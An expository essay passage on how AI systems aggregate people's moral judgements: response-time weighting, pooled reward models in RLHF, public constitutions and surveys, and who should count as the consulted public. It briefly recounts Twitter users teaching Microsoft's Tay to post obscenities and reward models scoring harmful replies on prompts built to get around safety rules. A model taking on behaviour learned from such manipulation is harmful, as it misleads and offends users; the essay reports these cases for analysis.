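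That result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest drift-diffusion model, which predicts that someone with a fixed preference will take as long over unusual answers as over usual ones. The slowness makes sense if the preference varies from one session to the next, because people are slow and unpredictable when nearly indifferent. The estimator of Echenique and colleagues can handle this because it allows each answer to come from a different strength of preference.

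### How caution varies

It handles differences in caution much less well. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* fitted a type of drift-diffusion model to timed choices by British and Chinese students. In one experiment, participants had to imagine that they could save one person, such as a soldier, only by causing the death of another, such as a nun. Other experiments used groups of people. The researchers predicted the answers from values that American students had given to the same characters, on a scale where a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points.

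*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports that these American values predicted both choices and response times well in the two countries, once the model allowed for a biased starting point. Chinese participants started 57 percent of the way towards "do nothing", while British participants started 10 percent of the way there in one experiment and showed no clear bias in the other.

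A bias of that size would badly distort the results of a method that assumes everyone starts from the middle. In the basic drift-diffusion model, an indifferent person who starts 57 percent of the way from the middle to "do nothing" will choose it about 79 percent of the time. Those answers will take 0.5 units of time on average, and the "do something" answers will take 1.3. The estimator gives answers at those times weights of about 1.0 and 0.06, so it would treat an indifferent person as someone who clearly wants the machine to do nothing.

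It is debatable whether this is an error. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and a head start for doing nothing could reflect that belief, but even then the weights would exaggerate it.

The fitted thresholds also varied. On that model's scale, the threshold was 158 in China and 69 in Britain in the experiments with groups of people, but 145 in the British experiment with individuals, so it seems to depend on the question as well as the culture. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources* also suggests, based on experiments with 122 people, that caution in moral decisions has more than one source. It examined the moral content of the behaviour participants judged and whether they expected to learn more about it.

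Echenique and colleagues prove that when people's thresholds differ, the method's estimate approaches the lowest threshold in the population rather than the average. Suppose half the public has a threshold of 1 and the other, more cautious half has a threshold of 2. The method will treat everyone as if their threshold were 1. A cautious person who favours A by 1 point will take about 1.9 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for someone in the other half who favours A equally strongly. The cautious person's answer will therefore add only about 0.14 to the total instead of 1.

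### Hidden weights

Response time also includes the time it takes to read the question and press a button, which psychologists call non-decision time. If a unit is eight seconds, somebody who answers in two seconds gets a weight of 3.0. If the same person takes two more seconds to read the question, the weight drops to 1.0.

Those two seconds could come from reading in a second language, using a screen reader, having a hand tremor, or owning an old phone with a slow connection. Older people also tend to respond more slowly than younger people. So a survey that never asks about age, nationality or disability could still give some groups less weight than others, without anyone choosing this or easily noticing it. For example, in a survey about whether young patients should get kidneys before old ones, older respondents might count for the least even though they have the most to lose.

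Population weights alone wouldn't fix this. They could restore older people's share of the sample, but multiplying by response-time weights would still make each older person's answer count for less.

Echenique and colleagues offer two partial remedies. If everyone has the same non-decision time, a more elaborate formula can estimate and subtract it. Without that correction, the estimated threshold grows without limit as the sample gets larger. Echenique and colleagues leave the harder case, in which delays differ from person to person, for future work. They also suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as users of one interface or members of one demographic pool. But then the designers have to collect the personal information that the method was supposed to make unnecessary, and people within each group will still differ.

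Better experiments can remove some of the delay. In the study comparing British and Chinese students, participants first saw each dilemma with the characters hidden behind symbols, so they could read the rest of the text before the clock started. This reduces delays caused by slow reading, but not those caused by slow hands or slow phones.

### Instant clicks

Some very quick answers come from people who haven't read the question. The same researchers tried to screen them out by dropping the fastest and slowest 2.5 percent of each set of trials, along with the participants whose times were most erratic. Echenique and colleagues' method does the reverse and gives the fastest answers the most weight. For very short times, the weight is roughly:

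w_b(t) ≈ b/t − 1/b

With a threshold of 1, an answer given in 0.05 units (0.4 seconds if a unit is eight seconds) gets a weight of 19. This does no harm under the model, where such quick answers almost never happen, but bored respondents on a real website do answer that quickly.

They would also happen if people knew how to gain influence. In the pantry example, suppose 4 percent of respondents decide to click A after 0.4 seconds, while everybody else answers honestly. If the designers have fixed the threshold at 1, the estimate becomes:

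0.96 × (−0.6) + 0.04 × 19 = +0.18

The donation now goes to A. The problem could get worse if the designers estimate the threshold from the data, because the estimate relies on the quickest answers. A batch of instant clicks would lower the threshold and reduce the weight of everyone who took a normal amount of time.

Designers could ignore any answer that takes less than a second, but an answer just over a second would still get a weight of about 7. A stricter limit would start to remove the honest people with strong preferences whom the method is meant to find. If everyone learns that quick answers count for more, everyone will hurry, so response times will no longer be much of a guide to how strong people's preferences are, and the judgements will probably get worse. Rewarding slow answers would be even easier to exploit, since respondents could just leave the page open before answering.

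### Does intensity belong in a moral judgement?

Even if designers could measure intensity perfectly, they would still have to decide whether it should count. For the food pantries there is a decent case that it should, at least if the forty people feel strongly because their neighbours would go hungry and the sixty would only save a short drive. Intensity would then be a rough guide to people's stakes, though some people feel strongly about decisions that hardly affect them.

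The case is weaker when people are judging what is right. Under the drift-diffusion model, the log-odds that somebody chooses their favoured option are 2bv, which is 2 for the sixty people and 6 for the forty. Weighting people by strength is therefore the same as weighting them by how reliably they would repeat their own choice. Nitzan and Paroush's formula is similar, but it weights people by the log-odds that they are right, and people can reliably repeat a wrong choice. For example, a bigot who always favours people of one race will answer quickly and consistently.

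Quick answers can also come from familiarity or from following a simple rule. A nurse who has thought about kidney allocation for years may answer at once, and so may somebody who looks only at the patients' ages. The designers can't tell from response times which of the two to trust.

Still, ignoring intensity completely would be odd. Thinking an option monstrous is a different moral judgement from thinking it slightly worse than the alternative, but a simple vote records both in the same way. Designers can ask about that difference directly. The veto rule of Dong and colleagues does something like this, since it depends on which options people find unacceptable rather than on how fast they reject them. People can exaggerate their answers to such questions too, but at least they know what they are being asked.

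Response times may be more useful for deciding which questions need more work. If nearly everyone slows down on a particular pair of patients, the choice is probably close, and the designers could collect more answers about it or ask people for their reasons. They could also ask anyone who answered in half a second to reconsider the question. Neither step gives anyone extra votes, so a slow phone would not affect how much its owner's answers count.

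## How do language models combine people's judgements?

Companies that build language models have combined people's judgements for years. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters first see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Companies usually don't record how long raters take to choose. Software then fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the raters' choices. This produces a reward model, a program that can score any reply. Finally, further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

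Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human judgements and "quietly shape" what the company's language models learn to do. A reward model has no information about who gave which answer. If each reply can have any score, fitting one score per reply when raters disagree therefore amounts to a Borda count, as with the pooled answers described earlier.

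Small technical choices can change the rule a language model uses to combine people's judgements. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's answer, discarding the size of the majority. The same fitting procedure then produces Copeland's rule, under which a 51 to 49 split counts as much as unanimity.

The last step can magnify a majority:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(k × score)

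Here k measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two replies that the model gave equally often before training. With k = 5, the model will give the majority's reply 88 percent of the time.

The Borda count's dependence on which other options are listed matters more for language models than for cars, because a language model can easily produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. Now add a paraphrase of B that everybody finds slightly worse than B:

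| People | Best (2 points) | Middle (1 point) | Worst (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
| 40 | B | Paraphrase of B | A |

B now beats A by 140 points to 120, though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but developers must decide which replies count as similar.

### Strong preferences in a pooled score

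*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) compares the pooled score with average utility. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of usefulness from the extra text, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 points. But four-fifths of the raters prefer the reply without it, so the reward model scores that reply higher and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

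The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, so a student who badly needs the grant can rank that reply first but can't give it extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this isn't always bad, since a system that followed the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A pooled model can also overrule the majority. In the earlier example, 51 people ranked staying on course first and 49 ranked it last, but the model put the pavement first. It does this even if the 51 feel strongly enough that staying on course also has the highest average utility.

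The Borda count and average utility rank replies the same way when raters differ only by random noise, and the noise is of the same kind for every reply. This condition fails when raters disagree mainly about particular replies, as with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

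### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility an alignment method can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

They measure each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose with some noise:

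P(chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

A larger β means more predictable choices. With β = 5, somebody with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite 99.3 percent of the time, and somebody with a preference of 0.1 picks it 62 percent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose a fifth of the raters value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every reply, including the special one, then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The special reply's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08, but the data don't show which reply is special, so with a long list of replies any method will almost certainly pick a worse one.

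Pooling has a distortion of at most the square of that figure, about 6.4, if the language model is free to adopt any reply. In practice, the penalty for drifting keeps it near its original behaviour, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Three replies are enough for an example:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
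| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model will score B above A, because B beats C slightly more often than A does. This does no harm as long as the model can learn to produce C. But if the original model almost never produced C, the penalty may prevent the model from learning to do so. In that case, training will push it towards B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility.

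An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use the scores and instead looks for a way of replying that no other permitted way would beat more than half the time. Here it would choose A, which beats B in 71 percent of direct comparisons. When majority preferences form a cycle, it assigns probabilities to several replies. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is never worse than the unavoidable 2.5, with or without the penalty.

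These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how much average utility a real chatbot loses this way. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, but recording response times might help if the assumptions discussed earlier hold.

### A constitution from the public

Some companies have also collected public judgements openly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment builds on a method that trains a model to prefer replies that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution.

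The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

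Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86 percent of each group agree with another. Both statements have about 86 percent support overall, but multiplying the two groups' shares gives scores of 0.67 and 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would be included. Each member of the smaller group affects the score more than each member of the larger group, so the rule works like a group weight.

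*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a fair description for minorities scattered across the groups. If a tenth of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.81 and pass easily.

The researchers made several other decisions that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements so that an idea suggested by several people wouldn't count more than once. They left it to the model to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict.

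They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's version emphasised impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language.

On political questions, the model trained on the public's constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants may have wanted a model that sounded less like the public, but it is hard to be sure, because none of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Both models also learned helpfulness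 from the same collection of human comparisons, so the public's principles supplemented the usual training.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each judged between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four replies to each prompt. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

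A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

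Researchers and software looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. Without holding a vote, OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to judge, such as mass political manipulation. This makes sense, because somebody can like one persuasive political message without wanting a company to send out a million of them. But it means the public only gave advice, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

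In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published a dataset from the same multi-country project, covering 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good reply. Participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. One way of scoring replies gives each criterion this weight:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

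Only the person who added a criterion rated it. If they gave it a 10, its weight is 10, the same as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average. Adding up the ratings would have given weights of 10 and 80. The formula gives one enthusiastic person a lot of influence, and anyone who knew about it would have a reason to add criteria and rate them 10. Hitzig and colleagues say that better formulas may exist and invite others to try them.

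They also made a shorter version with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version for this question doesn't mention religion.

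To test the scores, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 percent of the time, while the crowd's average ranking favoured it in about 75 percent of pairs. The scores therefore predict the average better than they predict any one person's preferences.

### Replacing the jury as values change

Survey results can go out of date. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system that can follow such changes without expensive retraining.

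Software first learns a small set of scoring functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, as with a preference vector, except that the software finds the features itself. The language model then writes several candidate replies, a jury of the personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To add new people to the pool of jurors later, researchers ask them a few of the original questions and estimate only their weights.

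Because there is no preference data from the future, Freedman tested the idea on invented groups of people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The groups placed different weights on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In the sixteenth-century group, three-quarters were "traditionalists" with an average weight of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on authority. In the twenty-first-century group, 70 percent were "progressives" with an average weight of 1.2 on equality and −0.4 on authority. Juries of 30 then chose among replies about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

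When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven cases out of nine. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite under the two rules that rely on first places, and the twentieth-century jurors' favourite under Borda and Copeland. This is probably because the sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the others did, so they ranked the same reply first.

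The test shows that the parts work together and that the voting rule can matter a great deal when a jury is divided. It provides little evidence about moral change, because Freedman wrote the groups' values by hand and gave the software the six features that a real system would have to discover. If nobody in the original data cared about some future moral concern, the learned functions may be unable to express it, in which case new jurors' weights won't help.

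Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can lag behind the public's. If the jury contains people from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the public's values move by at most δ per round, the error from out-of-date jurors is at most:

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five rounds this is 2δ, because the average juror joined two rounds ago. Keeping fewer rounds makes the jury more current but also smaller, so its make-up depends more on chance. Doing so could also make the system follow day-to-day changes of mind that don't reflect a real shift in values.

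### One standard, personal models, or several answers

All of these projects produce one standard for everyone, or at least one reply. A shared standard is useful because outsiders can read it and argue about it, but whenever people disagree, someone's view is overruled.

Personalised models avoid this by fitting a reward model to each user, and Halpern and colleagues describe methods that need only a handful of comparisons. Personalisation makes sense for tone or length, but it works badly when the reply affects other people. In one CoVal prompt, an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A model fitted to his preferences would presumably help him. In their criteria, participants instead asked for a warning about the legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype. Even when nobody else is affected, personalised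 models can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

A company can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes rules that apply everywhere and limit what can change from place to place.

A third possibility is to report the disagreement, by showing several answers or summarising the main positions. Some participants in CoVal wanted this for a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. To do this, the system needs information about where people disagree, which a single score doesn't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply, and tested them on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One of the models detected more disagreement in the mixed data than in either kind of judgement alone, even though the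 data didn't specify which raters had judged which quality. Differences between replies explained 53% of the variation in its scores when it was trained on the mixed data, compared with 77% and 89% when it was trained on each kind of judgement separately.

They also tried judging each reply by the bottom of its range of scores, a cautious approach that resembles putting the worst-off group first. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 25 percent of prompts designed to get around safety rules. The cautious version reduced this to 13 percent and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies.

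Reporting disagreement is most useful when a person will make the final decision. Software that sends surplus food to one of two pantries has to pick one, even when people disagree about which. It also isn't always right to present both sides of a dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

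### What companies say about their raters

Companies have disclosed quite a lot about the people in these public projects. OpenAI published its participants' countries and summary statistics about the group. Huang and colleagues explain that they couldn't match their sample to the population by race because their survey company didn't track it. They also report that the raters who compared the finished models were in the United States, recruited through Surge AI and paid at least $15.50 an hour.

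Those disclosures cover a few thousand people at most. The raters behind ordinary training data are usually anonymous, as Echenique and colleagues note. Without information about them, outsiders can't tell whether young men or Americans are overrepresented, and nobody can calculate population weights.

Anonymity can also make the aggregation worse. If developers know that two answers came from the same person, they can learn which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two linked comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, while one is not. Developers could link answers without identifying anyone by giving each rater a random code.

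## Who belongs to the public whose judgement counts?

Even a company that knew exactly who its raters were would have to decide whom they should represent. Population weights can make a sample match American adults, but someone must first choose American adults as the population to match. That choice determines who has standing, meaning whose judgement counts at all.

Designers have to decide whose judgements count before they collect any because, as Seth Baum argues, a vote on who gets to vote would itself need a list of voters. They can't leave this decision to the machine either, since they first have to program it to learn from some people and not others. Baum concludes that consulting the public can reduce how far designers impose their own values, but can't eliminate it.

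Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. In 1998, voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while people in Great Britain did not vote and were represented only by their government. A unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called those borders arbitrary. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that both could be sincere democrats. Another referendum would not have settled their disagreement, since they would also have disagreed about who should vote in that one.

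The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't solve the problem of who should have a say. Arrhenius replies that we can't solve it by voting, but might be able to by argument. Utilitarians think we should maximise well-being, but they don't define well-being by asking which definition would maximise it. In the same way, democrats can work out who should have a say from a principle and the facts. This seems right, and it is compatible with Baum's view, because designers who have to choose the public themselves can still give reasons that other people can criticise.

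Those reasons matter because whoever controls the list can influence the result. Baum adds in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could change the society the machine learns from, through fertility policy or genocide.

### The all-affected principle

The best-known answer to the boundary problem is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. The fallout will harm Americans if the test is over Nevada, but only Mexicans if it is near the border. Americans vote for the border. If citizenship determines who gets a say, nothing is wrong with this vote. A real example is Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had hardly any say over it, although they would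 have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. Suppose a carmaker must choose between leaving its software alone and installing an update that makes the roads more dangerous for cyclists. If "affected" means that the decision changes your situation, cyclists should have a say if the carmaker installs the update but not if it doesn't. Nobody would know whether to ask them until the carmaker had decided.

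The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Almost any decision could have gone another way that affected someone else, so he concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone on earth would get to vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. Lagerspetz (2015), who reports this conclusion in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries, and on this reading it doesn't draw any.

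On Arrhenius's narrower reading, a person has a stake in a decision if they would be better off under one of the available options than under another. Cyclists have a stake in the update whichever way the decision goes, while people on an island without cars have none. If an effect on a person is uncertain, their influence should decrease as the probability of the effect decreases.

Including too many people might be harmless if, as Goodin argued, those with nothing at stake would vote randomly and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that in real life they would often vote on trivial interests or old prejudices, and gives the example of a million such people voting on a decision that matters to 1,000 others.

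Even random votes don't cancel out well enough to leave the decision to the people with something at stake. If a million people vote at random, one side typically leads by √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes, which is as many votes as the people with something at stake have. If those 1,000 people all wanted the same thing, they would get it only about 84 percent of the time. If 50.1 percent of the million voted against them, the opposing side would lead by 2,000 votes among the million, and the 1,000 would lose.

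### A car sold worldwide

Suppose a company sells the same self-driving car worldwide and wants the public to choose two of its settings: what the car does when its brakes fail, and how fast it normally drives. The crash setting mostly matters to people on or near the roads the car uses, while the speed setting also matters to people who will never see the car, because speed affects pollution. Baum cites a study in which the energy a self-driving car used per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how it was programmed.

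The all-affected principle gives the two settings different publics. Whelan thought the principle had a serious defect because it would require a new electorate for every decision. That would be unworkable for a parliament but manageable for a survey, since researchers can draw a different sample for each question.

The company might prefer to ask only buyers and users, because they are easy to reach and it wants to please them. But in a crash that pits passengers against pedestrians, this would let the passengers' side decide. Users who volunteer can also be an unusual group. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and some of them soon taught it to post obscenities. Baum notes that people who kept coming back had more influence, as if they had voted many times.

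The citizens of a country are a more familiar public. Goodin's chapter "Proximity Principle, Adieu", in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), explains that territory used to be a sensible basis for voting because people who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty. Goodin thinks globalisation has made nearness a poor guide to all four.

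In the crash setting, however, nearness is still an excellent guide to who is affected, because a car can only hit people who are close to it. Citizenship is less accurate, because foreign residents and tourists cross the street too, and citizens who live abroad mostly don't. Arrhenius mentions a similar problem in Stockholm, where city residents could vote on a congestion charge but people who commuted from the suburbs could not. Territory is a much weaker guide for chatbots, whose effects aren't limited to people nearby.

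The best public for the crash setting is probably everyone the car may harm, but designers need to define harm carefully. Arrhenius warns about "nosy preferences", such as a person's disgust at what the neighbours read. Someone in another country may be upset that a car treats men and women equally, but that doesn't put them at risk. Designers also have to decide whether benefits count. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can give people a right to take part, which would exclude a blind person who would gain a way to get to work, while Arrhenius would include that person.

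Asking all of humanity avoids drawing boundaries between people. But *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that any values everyone shares, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to guide a machine. Nearly everyone wants cars to be fair, but people disagree about whether sparing the young is fair. A world survey makes more sense for the speed setting than for the crash setting, where most respondents would be people the car will never come near.

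A public that includes all of humanity includes serial killers. Baum asks whether designers should exclude such people, as some democracies exclude convicted criminals from voting. Somebody would then have to define who is unfit, and past definitions of madness are a reason to doubt that they would do it well.

The right public also depends on why the designers want to consult one. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the idea that it is wrong to coerce people through a machine's rules without giving them a say. If that is the reason, the people who have to live with the rules belong in the public. If the aim is to find the right answer, Arrhenius notes, the public should consist of people who are likely to judge well, and these may include people with nothing at stake.

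### Those who can't answer

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents care a great deal about their children's interests. But parents and children can still have different opinions. Baum gives the example that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Older children could also answer many of these questions for themselves, so the designers also have to choose a minimum age.

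Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet. Designers could ask living people how much they care about the future, but the answers vary widely with the method. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated people's discount rates, meaning how much less they value something for each year they have to wait. The estimates ran from −6 percent, which means caring more about later events, to infinity, or not caring about them at all. An injury 50 years from now counts about 61 percent as much as one today if the rate is 1 percent a year, and about 9 percent as much if the rate is 5 percent.

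The alternative is a proxy, somebody who answers on behalf of a person who can't. A proxy for future people has to answer "What would people in 2100 want us to do?" rather than "How much do you care about people in 2100?", which measures the proxy's own concern. The proxy would need to know something about how the decision will affect those people and have a reason to answer honestly.

Ordinary proxy voters have a reason to represent people faithfully, because those people chose them and can complain afterwards. Future people can't choose, instruct or dismiss a proxy. Lagerspetz therefore denies that giving them one lets them take part, although he accepts that the arrangement might lead to morally better decisions.

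Designers would also have to decide how many votes the proxies get. If 8 billion living people had one vote each and proxies cast one for each of 100 billion future people, the proxies would cast 93 percent of the votes. Baum raises the same problem for AI systems, which may one day deserve standing and could be copied by anybody in huge numbers. He adds that excluding them just because they would outvote humans would resemble apartheid. A designer could give the proxies a fixed share, such as a tenth of the votes, but would have to justify that share.

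Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks the principle doesn't require us to give future people a say, because we can't affect people who live several generations from now. That sounds absurd, but a well-known argument supports something similar. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If a person in 2200 would never have existed under a cleaner policy, it is hard to say that the dirtier one made that person worse off. Many philosophers think we can still wrong future people in such cases, and a designer who agrees will want a reason other than the all-affected principle for giving them a say.

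It isn't clear that animals make moral judgements that could be measured. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but Baum points out that they don't know what it is like to be a cow and have to make sweeping assumptions about the results. Even if they learned that cows want more space, that would be a preference rather than a moral judgement, and people would still have to judge how much it matters.

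Baum's example is a robot that manages livestock. If it learns only from humans, it may continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals. If it also gives the animals standing, it may treat them better, produce less meat, or, in the extreme case, set them free.

*Defining the demos* argues that only agents can have a vote, and that a democracy should protect others with interests by limiting what voters may do to them instead of giving them all a vote. Similarly, a robot could follow a rule against treating animals in certain ways, whatever the survey results. This seems more honest than inventing opinions for animals, though people would still have to write the rule.

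### One standard or several?

The Moral Machine's clusters of countries are an obvious argument for local rules, since visitors in the Southern cluster favoured the young more strongly than those in the Eastern one. Such a difference can change what a car does. Suppose a car must hit either two adults or one child, and each death scores −1. If people in one region add −0.5 for a child, the child's death scores −1.5 and the two adults' deaths score −2, so the car hits the child. If people in another region add −1.2, the child's death scores −2.2 and the car hits the adults. Under one worldwide rule, cars in one of these regions would act against the preferences of the people who live there.

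But the clusters differed much more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction, so local rules would often produce the same decision. The clusters are also odd units for self-government. Japan and Pakistan were in the same cluster, but few people in either country would expect to share traffic rules for that reason.

A more serious objection is that local majorities can endorse discrimination. Visitors from more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. If cars there followed that preference, poor pedestrians would be in the most danger in the countries where they were already worst off. Local voters could also decide that cars should spare residents before tourists, much as the voters in Arrhenius's example sent the fallout to Mexico.

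Making the public larger doesn't remove the preference for people of high status, because the worldwide average showed it too. A better arrangement is to prohibit some distinctions everywhere and let each country decide the rest. Cars could ignore status in every country, as the German ethics commission proposed for Germany, while each country decided how cautiously cars should approach a crossing. Age would be a difficult case, because the Moral Machine's visitors and the German commission disagreed about it.

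### Sen's liberal paradox

Some decisions shouldn't belong to any public, even a local one. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius sees no conflict with the all-affected principle, because people can have a say without having a vote, as the men would if they pleaded their case and left the decision to her.

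The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a little personal control of this kind can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people he called Prude and Lewd:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

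Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but likes even more the thought of Prude having to read it.

If Prude and Lewd each control whether they read a book, Prude chooses nobody reading it over reading it, and Lewd chooses reading it over nobody reading it. So Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, which beats Prude reading it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so every option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible rankings, always produce a best option, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

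The trouble comes from each person's opinion about what the other reads. Surveys of moral judgement collect many such opinions, since their questions are about what people in general ought to do.

Baum and Slavkovik apply Sen's idea to personal devices. Somebody who thinks nudity is wrong may want their phone to block pictures of it, and combining all users' views about what is acceptable would violate that person's autonomy. The designer can let each user control their own phone and ignore what users think of each other's settings. In Sen's example, Lewd would then read the book and Prude wouldn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. That seems a small drawback, since the designer would otherwise be pushing Prude to read an unwanted book, partly because Lewd likes the idea.

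Personal control is harder to justify when a device puts other people at risk. A picture filter mostly affects the phone's owner, but a car's crash setting can kill a stranger. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that some people should still be able to block decisions by shared systems. For example, a doctor could block a decision by software that chooses which patients to treat first. This right would come from the doctor's professional role, not from owning the software.

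### Several agreements instead of one

Designers could sort people into groups and find an agreement for each group, as a compromise between a single standard and a separate setting for each person. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, developed a way to do this without fixing the number of groups in advance.

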